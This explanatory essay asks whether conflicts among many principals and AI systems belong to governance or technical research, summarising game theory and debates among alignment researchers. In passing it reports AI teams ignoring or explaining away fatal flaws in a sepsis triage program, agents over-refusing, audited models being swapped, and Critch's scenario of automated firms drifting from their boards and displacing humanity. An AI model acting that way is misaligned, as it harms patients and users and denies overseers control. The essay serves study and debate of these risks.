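# Do conflicts among many people and many AI systems belong to governance or to technical research?

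## What are multi-principal AI problems, and what counts as governance or technical work?

A multi-principal AI problem arises when AI systems serve several people or organisations whose aims conflict. The parties may share one system, as when millions of people with different politics use the same chatbot, or each may have its own, as when two companies send software agents to negotiate a contract. Either way, someone has to decide whose wishes count and how much, and someone has to enforce the result. Some researchers regard this as political work, best left to legislatures, courts and regulators. Others think it contains mathematical and engineering problems that legislation cannot solve.

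### Principals, agents and loyalty

A principal is a person, group or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. Economists use the same word for anyone who hands a task to someone else, so a house seller is the principal of an estate agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a principal with some independence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower definition for agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent receives a broad goal from a human, splits it into smaller tasks, acts through tools such as databases or other programs, looks at the results and revises its plan until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. People check on it much less often than it acts.

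Single-principal alignment means getting one AI system to do what its one principal wants. Researchers have not solved this, least of all for agents that must deal with other people. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a test of 13 leading models, each representing one party while a counterparty pushed back. Some models refused selectively and others refused far too much. Careful prompting helped, and so did training small models to imitate a well-prompted larger one, but with both methods, models that leaked less to the other side also refused more.

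*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents can be successfully aligned with different actors and still end up in conflict if the actors' interests diverge. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls alignment a "vertical" problem, between a machine and a person whose wishes have priority. It calls problems between several principals "horizontal", because each principal's preferences deserve some weight and none has priority over the rest. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) does not separate the two so sharply. It treats alignment as multi-agent from the start, arguing that there is no single set of human interests for a system to match.

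### The four cases

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguish four cases by whether there is one human or many, and one AI system or many. They call the relationship between the humans and the AI systems delegation, meaning that people who want something done hand responsibility for it to a machine. A town that takes its water from a reservoir can illustrate all four cases.

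- **Single/single:** the town has one AI system, which runs its pumps.
- **Single/multi:** the town has several systems, say one for the pumps, one for water prices and one for repairs.
- **Multi/single:** two towns share the reservoir and jointly own one system that runs it.
- **Multi/multi:** two towns share the reservoir and each has its own system.

Only the cases with more than one human party raise multi-principal problems, and Critch and Krueger expect commercial and political incentives to push powerful systems towards such cases. They count an institution as a single stakeholder when it is organised and united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, but they leave open how to tell when that holds. A town whose farmers and householders are fighting over water for crops and lawns is a multi-principal problem even without counting its neighbours.

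### Two towns and a reservoir

In a multi/multi case, two towns might draw on one reservoir, each through its own AI agent. Each agent can either limit its pumping or overdraw. If both limit their pumping, the reservoir stays healthy and each town gets a benefit of 2. If both overdraw, the water level falls and each town gets 1. If only one overdraws, its town gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each cell below lists Town A's benefit first.

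| | Town B restrains | Town B overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Town A overdraws** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that is perfectly loyal to Town A will overdraw whatever Town B does. If Town B restrains, Town A gets 2 by restraining and 3 by overdrawing. If Town B overdraws, Town A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by overdrawing. Overdrawing is better by one unit either way, so in game theory terms it strictly dominates restraining. Town B's agent faces the same payoffs and also overdraws, so each town gets 1 when both could have had 2.

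Neither agent has malfunctioned. An engineer would find no disloyalty to fix in either one, and a more loyal agent would overdraw just as readily. If an agent held back out of goodwill, its own town would lose one unit, whatever the neighbour did, and the neighbour would gain two.

Three terms from game theory describe what has gone wrong:

- An **equilibrium** (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is an outcome from which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Both towns overdrawing is an equilibrium, since a town that switched to restraint alone would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only one in the table.
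- A **Pareto improvement** is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A move from 1 each to 2 each is a Pareto improvement. An outcome that leaves no room for such a change lies on what economists call the Pareto frontier.
- A **social dilemma** is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all end up worse off than if all had cooperated.

The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers at the Rand Corporation tried out on colleagues in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs (here 3, 2, 1, 0), not their exact values. It does not require comparing a unit of benefit in one town with a unit in the other. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so better information about the neighbour would not solve the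 towns' problem. The players also do not have to be selfish. They face the same dilemma if they pursue some other goal, such as the good of the town they serve.

Taking turns would not help much either. A town that overdrew alone one year and held back alone the next would average 1.5, which is more than 1 but less than 2.

A game is "mixed-motive" when the players' interests partly overlap and partly clash, as they do here. Such games are common. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of all 144 games with two players, two moves each and strictly ranked outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Hammond and colleagues define "conflict" as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that falls short of the Pareto frontier, which covers wars and lawsuits as well as drained reservoirs.

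Hammond and colleagues separate conflict from miscoordination, in which the agents want the same thing but fail to get it. In one of their experiments, two copies of an older language model had been trained on different driving customs, one American (pull over to the right for an ambulance) and one Indian (pull over to the left). The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both drivers wanted the ambulance to get through, so a shared convention would solve their problem. It would not solve the towns' problem, because each town would profit from breaking any convention they adopted. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems become more capable, while greater capability may make conflict worse.

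Repeated interaction or a conditional promise can get the towns out of the dilemma. If the towns face the same choice every year, with no known last year, each agent can respond to the other's overdrawing by overdrawing the next year, and restraint can become an equilibrium. A conditional promise can produce restraint in a single round. Suppose Town A's agent commits to restraint if, and only if, Town B's agent chooses restraint. Town B's agent then gets 2 for restraint and 1 for overdrawing, so it chooses restraint, and so does Town A's. But the promise works only if Town B's agent has good reason to believe it and Town A's agent can tell what Town B's is doing.

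The towns could also merge their two systems into one, which is the multi/single case. A single controller could choose restraint for both towns, which would remove the dilemma. The towns would still have a conflict, because in a drought the controller would have to decide which one goes short of water, and the table gives no basis for that decision.

### Six tasks

Behind the phrase "solving the conflict" there are at least six separate jobs.

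1. **Deciding whose claims count.** The two towns, presumably. But farmers downstream also depend on the river, and so will people who have not been born yet.
2. **Choosing a rule for weighing them.** The towns could split the water equally, or by population, or give priority to whoever arrived first.
3. **Finding out what people want.** Each town has a reason to exaggerate its thirst.
4. **Reaching a deal.** Many divisions of the water would beat overdrawing for both sides, and the towns have to settle on one of them.
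5. **Making promises credible.** A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect will be kept.
6. **Enforcing them.** Something has to happen to a town that cheats.

The first three tasks correspond to a list by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) examines proposals to have AI systems follow the combined ethical views of society. It argues that there is no single combined view, because the result depends on who has standing, how designers measure people's views and how they aggregate them. Designers cannot leave these choices to the machine, because any process for making them already assumes some answer. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in the United States, where women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Designers can easily make such a choice without noticing.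 For example, a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers gives them standing but not the people who breathe its exhaust.

This is a strong argument against expecting a clever enough algorithm to do all six tasks unaided. It is a weaker argument for excluding engineers, since someone still has to build the system that measures and aggregates. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also doubts aggregation procedures, and adds that when people endorse a principle through a democratic process, it gains a legitimacy that binds them in a way that good arguments alone do not.

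Dafoe and colleagues list communication, commitment and institutions among the capabilities that cooperation requires. These help parties reach deals, make their promises credible and enforce them. By institutions they mean sets of rules that structure behaviour, from informal norms to constitutions. They also repeat a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, and so changing the game itself, is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

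*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) gives some idea of how the work might divide between governance and technical research. It presents a protocol (a shared set of message formats and rules) for agents that answer to different principals, such as two engineers' coding agents editing the same files. One person who owns all the agents can settle any clash between them, but nobody has that authority when the agents have several independent owners. In the protocol's stricter mode, agents must therefore announce what they intend to do before they do it. A coordinating program looks for overlaps, and if a clash goes unresolved for too long, it freezes the disputed material until someone with authority rules on it. In a trial with three agents reviewing code, coordination took about 69 seconds when a human mediated and the agents took turns, and about 3 seconds with the protocol. This is progress on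 reaching agreements, and it also helps with enforcement. But people still have to choose the arbiter, and the protocol works with whichever one they name.

So the two camps disagree about who can do which task. Someone could consistently think that only a legislature can decide whose claims count and that only a cryptographer can make certain promises credible.

### Governance, technical research and the ground they share

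Governance means using law, regulators, treaties, courts, standards bodies and company policy to make rules, enforce them, and give the people under them grounds to accept them as rightful. Technical research means producing theorems, algorithms, protocols, measurements or engineered systems.

These definitions classify governance by its purpose and technical research by what it produces, so one piece of work can easily be both. The overlap, called technical AI governance, is technical research that produces tools for making or enforcing rules, such as a way to verify compliance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) counts it as a branch of governance. The paper excludes technical work that directly makes AI systems safer or better, except where it supports governance. On that view, a bargaining algorithm for the towns' agents is plain technical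 research until a water authority uses it to apply its rules, which makes it technical AI governance. The paper also warns against "techno-solutionism", the habit of seeking a technical fix for a problem that is partly about values. It expects some problems, such as giving affected countries a voice in international decisions, to need mostly non-technical answers.

An audit standard involves both governance and technical work. Suppose the two towns sign a treaty that caps withdrawals and requires an outside auditor to certify each town's agent before it can control the pumps. Setting the cap, deciding who appoints the auditor, and choosing the penalty for a breach are governance. But Town A could submit a well-behaved model for the audit and then connect a different one to the pumps. The treaty can forbid this, but the ban will have little effect unless someone can detect the swap, which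 is a technical problem.

Reuel and colleagues count it as an open technical problem to verify that the model in use is the one an auditor examined. In one scheme they describe, the developer loads the system into secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer designed to resist tampering. When the auditor has finished, the enclaves issue a certificate of exactly what the auditor examined, which goes into a public register. Each later output of the running system comes with its own certificate. If anyone has altered the system since the audit, the certificates do not match. A related method, the zero-knowledge proof, would let Town A prove that it is running the audited model without revealing the model's inner workings to Town B.

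Both methods need a great deal of extra computing, which so far limits their use on large models. Developers also update AI systems often, possibly more often than auditors can examine them, and every update breaks the match. More computing will not solve this problem, so the towns would have to decide which changes are small enough to go through without a new audit. An engineer can tell them what an update altered, but the towns have to negotiate how much unaudited change to tolerate in a neighbour's pumps.

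## Why do some researchers think these conflicts should be left to governance?

Several researchers think that most multi-principal problems depend on political choices, such as how far the towns will tolerate unaudited changes, and so belong to governance. They give four reasons: conflicts between people do not come from faulty software, societies have settled such conflicts mainly by making rules, computer scientists are not the best people to resolve them, and engineers have no authority to choose between other people's values.

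These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. Someone who wants to leave the conflicts to governance might think that technical research is useless against them, that it helps but cannot settle them alone, or only that skilled people have more urgent work. A funder who thought the research insufficient would still pay for it, along with legal work, but would stop if they thought it useless.

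### Conflicts that loyal software leaves in place

The two towns overdrew their reservoir even though their agents worked perfectly. In the terms of *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), the agents had direct alignment but lacked social alignment. Direct alignment, which is close to single-principal alignment, means that an AI system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on anyone else. Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. A system can have the first without the second because of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who never agreed to them.

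One of their examples is a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. The system does this, but it also makes users more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he left something he cared about out of the goal. If he learns about the polarisation and carries on, social alignment has failed. The software and the damage are the same in both cases, but an engineer can help in the first because Mark will welcome a fix, whereas in the second he will not install it unless somebody makes him.

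If society had a complete ranking of all the options and ran the AI system itself, the social problem would reduce to the direct one of making the system follow that ranking. Korinek and Balwit think this is unattainable, because people disagree and no general method turns their separate preferences into a complete and rational ranking. Society has only a partial ordering, which means it agrees on how some options compare but not others. The towns would agree that sharing the water is better than draining the reservoir, but not on which of them should go short in a drought. On this definition, a system is socially aligned if it never goes against what society does agree on. Where society doesn't agree, it may leave people free to choose for themselves. Otherwise, governance has to settle the matter. Larger groups tend to agree on less, so a nation usually has more of these gaps than a club.

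The remedies they propose include impact assessments, bans, minimum standards, rights to sue, and taxes. A tax can end a social dilemma without changing the software. In the towns' table, overdrawing always leaves the neighbour 2 units worse off, so suppose a water authority charges 2 units for overdrawing. If Town B restrains, Town A now gets 1 by overdrawing (3 minus the charge) and 2 by restraining. If Town B overdraws, Town A gets −1 by overdrawing and 0 by restraining. Restraint is now better by one unit either way, so the same loyal agents no longer overdraw. Any charge above 1 would be enough. But the authority needs power over both towns, and someone has to engineer a meter that neither town can tamper with.

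Until recently, society set norms only for the operators of AI systems and relied on them to pass the norms on. This fails if the operator ignores the norm or cannot get the system to follow it. Korinek and Balwit therefore want some norms to apply to AI systems directly, which may also make the norms easier to check. For example, it is easier to establish whether an algorithm is biased than whether an individual loan officer is. But such a norm is useless until somebody can build a system that obeys it. If their argument is sound, direct alignment (getting a system to do what its operator wants) is necessary but not sufficient, and they say that both direct and social alignment need solving.

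The argument is weaker as a reason to exclude other technical research. A conflict that starts in people's aims may still have a partly technical solution. The conditional promise also stopped the towns from overdrawing, without changing their aims.

Shah, Irpan and other safety researchers at Google DeepMind draw a similar line in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They sort the ways that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks, could severely harm humanity into four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A structural risk is harm that arises from how several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that no change to one person's behaviour or to one system would have prevented. In a footnote, they classify most failures in Critch and Krueger's multi/multi case as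 structural risks.

The paper then sets structural risks aside, on the grounds that the category is much bigger than the others, that each risk in it often needs its own approach, and that an AI developer will find such risks much harder to deal with because they often call for new norms or institutions. These are reasons for a company to limit the scope of its safety plan, since it cannot create a treaty by retraining its models, but they don't imply that a university cryptographer should avoid working on structural risks. Allan Dafoe, one of the paper's authors, had earlier led *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a technical research programme.

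Shah and colleagues add that much of their technical work will help with structural risks anyway. If developers can train a model towards any target, regulators can write rules in loose terms and expect models to follow them. Rohin Shah, the lead author, explained how this might work in a comment on Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He expected governments mostly to demand that AI systems have some property that nobody can define exactly, such as fairness. Researchers could work out which behaviour has the property, train the system to behave that way, and then make sure it still does so in unfamiliar situations. He thought that within a decade this could almost stop language systems from deceiving people into thinking they were human.

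### The record of laws and regulators

Shah argued from history in the September 2020 Alignment Newsletter, his weekly digest of AI safety research. He wrote that humanity has resolved conflicts of this sort through governance and regulation, apparently without relying much on technical research, and that he expected this to continue.

Shah made the argument as part of career advice for people with computer science skills. He compared working on intent alignment, which is roughly single-principal alignment, with working on the dangers that arise when many people and many AI systems interact. He judged the two on importance, neglect and tractability (how far a given amount of work gets you).

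| | Intent alignment | Dangers from many interacting parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Importance** | About a 10% chance of existential catastrophe if people concerned with the long-term future do nothing about it | Similar |
| **Neglect** | A huge amount of effort already | 10 to 100 times less effort, and less still from people with technical skills |
| **Tractability** | A single technical problem, with less uncertainty | Needs many kinds of expertise, so each unit of work goes less far |

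The effort figures cover only the effective altruism movement, which funds and staffs much of this research. Shah estimated the 10% himself and had heard figures from below 1% to 80%. Critch thought extinction was far more likely to come from interactions among many parties. Shah disagreed because he thought regulators and national security agencies would already be trying to prevent anything that dangerous.

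Shah was "pretty uncertain" which area to recommend to someone equally suited to both, and he was more inclined to steer people without a technical specialism towards governance. He also doubted that a problem is harder to work on because its solution is mostly institutional. If anything, it seemed easier to train some trusted experts than to solve a technical problem that had not yet taken shape. So by Shah's own account, the historical record is at most a reason to give technical work on these conflicts a lower priority.

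Governance has a mixed record. In the comments, Shah credited American institutions with roads, clean water, electricity, literate children and the absence of nuclear war. Critch's co-author on *ARCHES* replied that the same institutions were failing on climate change. Shah accepted that this counted against his position, but less than his critic believed. The objection seems fairly strong, because climate change is a social dilemma between states with no authority above them, and a contest between states that each have powerful AI would be more like that than like building roads. Still, a failure of governance is not evidence that more theorems would have helped. The claim that regulation managed without much technical research is also open to challenge, because some treaties have depended on technical methods of detecting violations.

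Shah also conceded that his optimism assumed no sudden, enormous jump in capability. His critic had asked him to imagine everyone waking up a million times smarter. Institutions that took decades to learn how to handle cars and power stations would struggle with a change that sudden.

By December 2025 Shah, now head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, was also worried about speed. He told Rob Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he spoke only for himself. He argued that if AI starts to speed up AI research, alignment work should speed up with it, because the two are so alike. He thought governance takes different skills, and suspected that people who work in it would not want to use AI to go faster. If he had to change careers, one of the two jobs he would most like was finding out how to speed up governance. He also put little faith in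 AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and preferred oversight by outside experts.

The interview was about AI governance in general, and Shah did not retract his 2020 argument. But that argument relied on institutions that would already be dealing with the danger, and he now sounds less sure that they will act quickly enough.

### Who is best suited to the work

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human preferences, thought that if researchers solved single-principal alignment, existing institutions might handle much of the rest. In a reply to Critch, he pointed out that people already know how to form firms and governments, and that an organisation can use an aligned AI system just as an individual can. AI systems that each represent one person can also take part in markets and democracies.

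Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain, and he saw two useful ways to address them. One was to improve the relevant institutions directly, in ways that anticipate AI, which he expected would mostly not look like AI research. The other was to make AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society in a good direction. He did not think computer scientists were the best people for either. Critch had rated computational social choice, which uses computer science to study group decisions such as voting, 7 out of 10 for its usefulness to human survival, and research on learning people's preferences 1 out of 10. The size of the gap surprised Christiano.

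This reasoning relies on comparative advantage, the economic idea that people should do the work at which their edge over others is greatest, even if they could be useful elsewhere. On this view, the towns mainly need a water board with sensible powers, and lawyers, hydrologists and local politicians know more about water boards than AI researchers do. Once the board exists, each town's loyal AI agent can argue the town's case there, as a human representative would. The argument is most convincing where a capable institution already exists or somebody can build one in time. Rival states, unlike two towns in the same country, often have no court above them.

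If Christiano is right, computer scientists' time is better spent on other problems, but work on these conflicts may still be technical. Mechanism design, for example, is a branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested parties produce a chosen outcome, and many of its results are theorems. Christiano's own suggestion of improving AI at socially useful tasks, such as helping people negotiate or draft agreements, is also technical research.

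Another commenter, Sammy Martin, argued that nobody can say in advance whether AI needs the same improvements in governance as everything else. Experiments with learning agents in social dilemmas might show that advanced AI is prone to coordinate in some damaging way, and a particular new regulation might then prevent it. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to rule this out, and said he was not asking anyone to put all their hopes on single-principal alignment.

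Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, gave an example in the comments on Critch's post. A company that wants to sell diagnostic equipment containing AI has to document every step of its development and quality control. The regulator can audit these records and keep the product off the market if the company's processes are not good enough. Holtman thought governments could regulate powerful AI systems in the same way without any new technology. He therefore gave research on making AI interpretable, fair and accountable a lower priority than technical problems that have no low-tech substitute.

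This is a good argument about overseeing companies. It applies less well to conflicts between rivals, because a medical regulator has legal power over the manufacturer, but neither town has legal power over the other.

### The right to choose

Even if engineers had a perfect record and nothing else to do, people could question their authority to settle these conflicts. If a researcher wrote an algorithm that divided the reservoir's water better than any committee could, the towns would still be entitled to ask who had appointed the researcher to decide.

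An article in The Conversation, published before Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, argued that treating alignment as a technical problem puts power in the wrong hands. It said that public debate and democratic institutions, rather than technologists, should decide which risks and values count. It warned that even companies that consult more widely can collect feedback from many people without ever letting them raise the bigger questions. It acknowledged that alignment research might be useful.

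Travis LaCroix of Durham University develops a fuller version of this argument in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He argues that an AI system can be misaligned in its objectives, because its formal goal is a poor stand-in for the real one; in information, because people cannot see or check what it is doing; or in its principals, because it serves some of the people it affects at the expense of others.

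LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will happen. Nobody can measure future crime, so developers train the software on arrest records, which largely reflect where the police have been. The software sends officers back to districts they already patrol heavily, the officers make more arrests there, and those arrests go into the next round of training data. The residents are the people the system affects most, but they usually cannot inspect it and have the least power to correct it.

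Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others, and may make them worse. Giving more groups a say, for instance, makes the goal harder to write down. LaCroix concludes that nobody can solve alignment permanently by design, and that institutions have to manage it continually, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it. Regulators and liability law can influence what developers aim for. Audits and incident reports can spread information, while public consultation and democratic oversight can change whose interests prevail.

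If this is right, engineering alone is not enough. LaCroix describes the account as a complement to technical work, and the audits, at least, depend on that work. LaCroix is also sceptical of relying on procedure alone. Some philosophers hold that an AI system can count as aligned if the people concerned agree that the process that set its goals was fair. LaCroix replies that a fair process can still produce a badly specified goal, or a system that nobody can inspect.

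The same paper conjectures that alignment will become less of a technical problem and more of a political one as AI systems become more general, spread more widely and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it had a narrow goal and few people had a direct stake in it. The number of people with a stake may matter more than the narrowness of the goal, since the towns would still fight over a pump controller even though its goal is very narrow.

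Christiano had similar reservations about handing political choices to a machine. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Critch's post, suggested an AI system that would collect everyone's wishes and combine them in some reasonable way. Christiano thought such a system was unlikely to replace the state and probably shouldn't.

But even if engineers lack the authority to make these choices, regulators don't necessarily have it. Critch had praised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for giving the public some control over how technology companies use data. Daniel Filan objected that this confuses Europeans with the European Union. Company boards already make firms serve some people's interests, he argued, and EU regulation makes them serve different interests of different people, which may not be an improvement. Regulation often shields established firms from newcomers, and the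 people who write it may know little about the activity they are regulating. Filan still thought that letting more people make demands on AI companies would probably be safer for humanity than leaving everything to boards and staff.

The legitimacy argument is strongest when applied to whose claims count and how to weigh them. Better algorithms will not answer it, because it does not depend on how good the algorithms are. The argument is much weaker once a legitimate body has made those choices and someone has to carry them out. Even if a parliament fixed each town's share of the water with full democratic authority, Town A could still swap the model in its pumps after the audit.

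## Why do others think they need technical research of their own?

Andrew Critch, who wrote *ARCHES* with David Krueger, wants governments to make rules for powerful AI, but he worries that they will ask for things nobody knows how to build. In the 2020 post that drew the replies from Shah and Christiano, Critch argued that companies have strong reasons to make an AI system do what its user wants, but weak reasons to study what happens when millions of such systems interact. He was mainly concerned with risks as serious as human extinction, but much of his reasoning also applies to smaller harms.

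### Who pays for which research

Critch expected single-principal alignment to advance with or without help from people who care about humanity's survival, because companies can sell obedient assistants and advertisers pay for research into what people want. He even thought that faster progress might do harm, because powerful systems would reach the market sooner and governments would have less time to agree on treaties.

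Critch took a similar view of research on keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions. He assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so better methods would lead to an earlier release but not a safer product. Christiano thought that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, and will make their products more reliable if doing so becomes easier. They disagreed about how companies behave, which neither had measured.

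Krueger also argues, in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, that nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but that the incentive to deploy a somewhat better one is huge because it does useful work. That system still makes mistakes, and nobody understands how it works. Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger". He adds that even if a system were perfectly obedient, someone would have to decide whom it should obey. If it obeys its developer, power becomes extremely concentrated, and if it obeys every user, the result may look a little like anarchy.

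### Harm with nobody responsible

Several interacting systems can hurt people even if no single owner has done anything a court would recognise as wrong. Critch thinks harm is easier to define and punish under most legal systems when it has a responsible party. If the two towns together drain the reservoir, each can blame the other. Critch expected such harms to become pressing soon after companies had learned to avoid the harms they cause alone, because their products would then be legal to sell.

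The number of interactions matters too. Suppose AI systems carry out a risky operation a million times, and the failures are independent. To be 55% confident that none ends in disaster, people need to be 99.99994% confident that each one won't, since 0.9999994 to the power of a million is about 0.55. A thousand successful laboratory trials provide far less confidence than that.

Some newer experiments support the idea that responsibility gets lost between agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95%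 of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving more patients and staying closer to the budget.

Teams favored money more than models working alone did. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, worked as a team, its programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than when it worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a different task.

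Srinivasan and colleagues found that team members tended to stick to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, and when they did see that patients would die, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent authorized to fix anything.

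All nine agents had the same principal and the same goal, so this only partly tests Critch's claim. Agents with rival principals would have more reasons to ignore problems. Any hospital manager might have suggested the remedy, but it took an experiment to show that it worked and that several equally sensible ideas did not.

### Too fast for regulators

Critch then predicted that once companies can build very powerful AI systems that obey their users, they will come under pressure to sell them, and the systems will spread widely. He expected the economy to become so complicated that people lose track of it, and events to move too quickly for human regulators to monitor, so that only algorithms will be able to monitor other algorithms. He wanted researchers to start working out an "algorithmic social contract", meaning the principles that algorithms should obey when dealing with people.

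He admitted that people could in principle agree to slow down instead. He doubted that existing law was developed enough to manage such an economy, but thought it much better than the replacements that many computer scientists naively propose. Shah's argument from the record of regulation depends on institutions having time to react, which Critch disputes.

Christiano suggested that obedient AI systems could help people understand and influence a more complicated society, in which case single-principal alignment would also solve much of this problem. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not automatically make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. He also opposed leaving the hard questions to future AI systems, because people who had not worked on those questions themselves would be less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable.

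### Research that makes a law possible

Critch thinks the most useful thing a computer scientist can do is prepare for what he calls governance demands. These are social and political pressures for AI technology to produce or avoid some large-scale effect, such as "AI technology should be fair" or "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". The researcher anticipates a demand that will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and publishes ways to meet it. This makes the demand easier to turn into law, because legislators and professional bodies usually have to show that their requirements are technically achievable.

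Suppose voters want each town's pump agent to prove that it has kept to its quota, without revealing how much water each factory uses. Manufacturers can call the rule unworkable, and may well believe it, if a method is ten years of research away. That claim is harder to defend once somebody has published a method. The first company to adopt it also gives the public evidence against competitors who say it can't be done. Critch warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even if doing so would help pass a law.

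Technical research has a modest role here, because the public still makes the demand and legislators still decide whether to act on it. It also matters which demands researchers help with, since a method can make a bad rule workable as easily as a good one. When Filan raised this, Critch agreed that researchers should focus on demands that are in fact legitimate.

In 2020, Critch gave each of ten existing fields a score out of 10 for how much new work in it would help humanity to survive. The scores were his subjective judgements. Three of the fields bear most directly on multi-principal problems.

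| Field | Score | What researchers in it study | Critch's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | How to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | Drug companies need certification, standard procedures and outside audits to work with dangerous viruses, but AI companies faced nothing similar |
| Computational social choice | 7 | Algorithms for making group decisions | Society will demand control over AI, and this is the most mature field for working out how |
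| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | How several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared setting | Companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people |

Critch's score of 2 is surprising given how much he worried about interaction. He did see value in the part of the field that studies how to get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because it might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of machines. But machines that cooperate better and faster than people do could also collude against them. People might gradually lose their influence, and machines might eventually replace them. He still gave the field 6 out of 10 for educational value, because researchers can learn from it how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well.

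### The production web

The 2020 post had no concrete account of how humanity might die out. Critch gave several the next year in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

In the first, technology companies sell an AI assistant that can do a manager's job. Firms that rely on it outcompete those that don't, and it soon replaces managers at every level, sometimes including the chief executive. Heavily automated firms in materials, construction and utilities start trading mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls the production web. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need for an audit. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people are sure the firms are working against them, they depend on the firms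 too heavily to shut them down. The firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then varies the details, but the ending is always the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but the firms move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries either relax theirs or fall behind.

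Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues even if somebody interferes with a participant, and in which it matters little who plays which part. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, and correcting one firm or AI system would not stop it. Somebody would have to ease the pressure or change how the firms deal with each other. Critch regards this as a problem of mechanism design, and complained that researchers who worried about extinction were leaving such processes mostly to the social sciences.

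### A new problem or an old one?

Kosoy was not convinced that the story called for a new kind of research, because the automated managers ruin the people who own them and so are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading, since the catastrophe would be as bad for the shareholders as for anyone else.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first checks in with the board regularly. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them, even after it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wants the others to stop, but they never reach a deal. Critch therefore saw the disaster as a failure of bargaining between boards. Christiano thought that an executive that keeps the board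 content day to day, while drifting further from what the board really wants, is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

They also disagreed about how much firms would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought they would lose very little. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income, in a world where the average is 99%, would lose only about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is even smaller, about 31%. Critch replied that small advantages add up. A country with a ruthless business culture could pull ahead of its rival, and the rival would then copy it, with no single step large enough to alarm a regulator. Christiano asked what would give the ruthless culture its initial lead, and did not get an answer that satisfied him.

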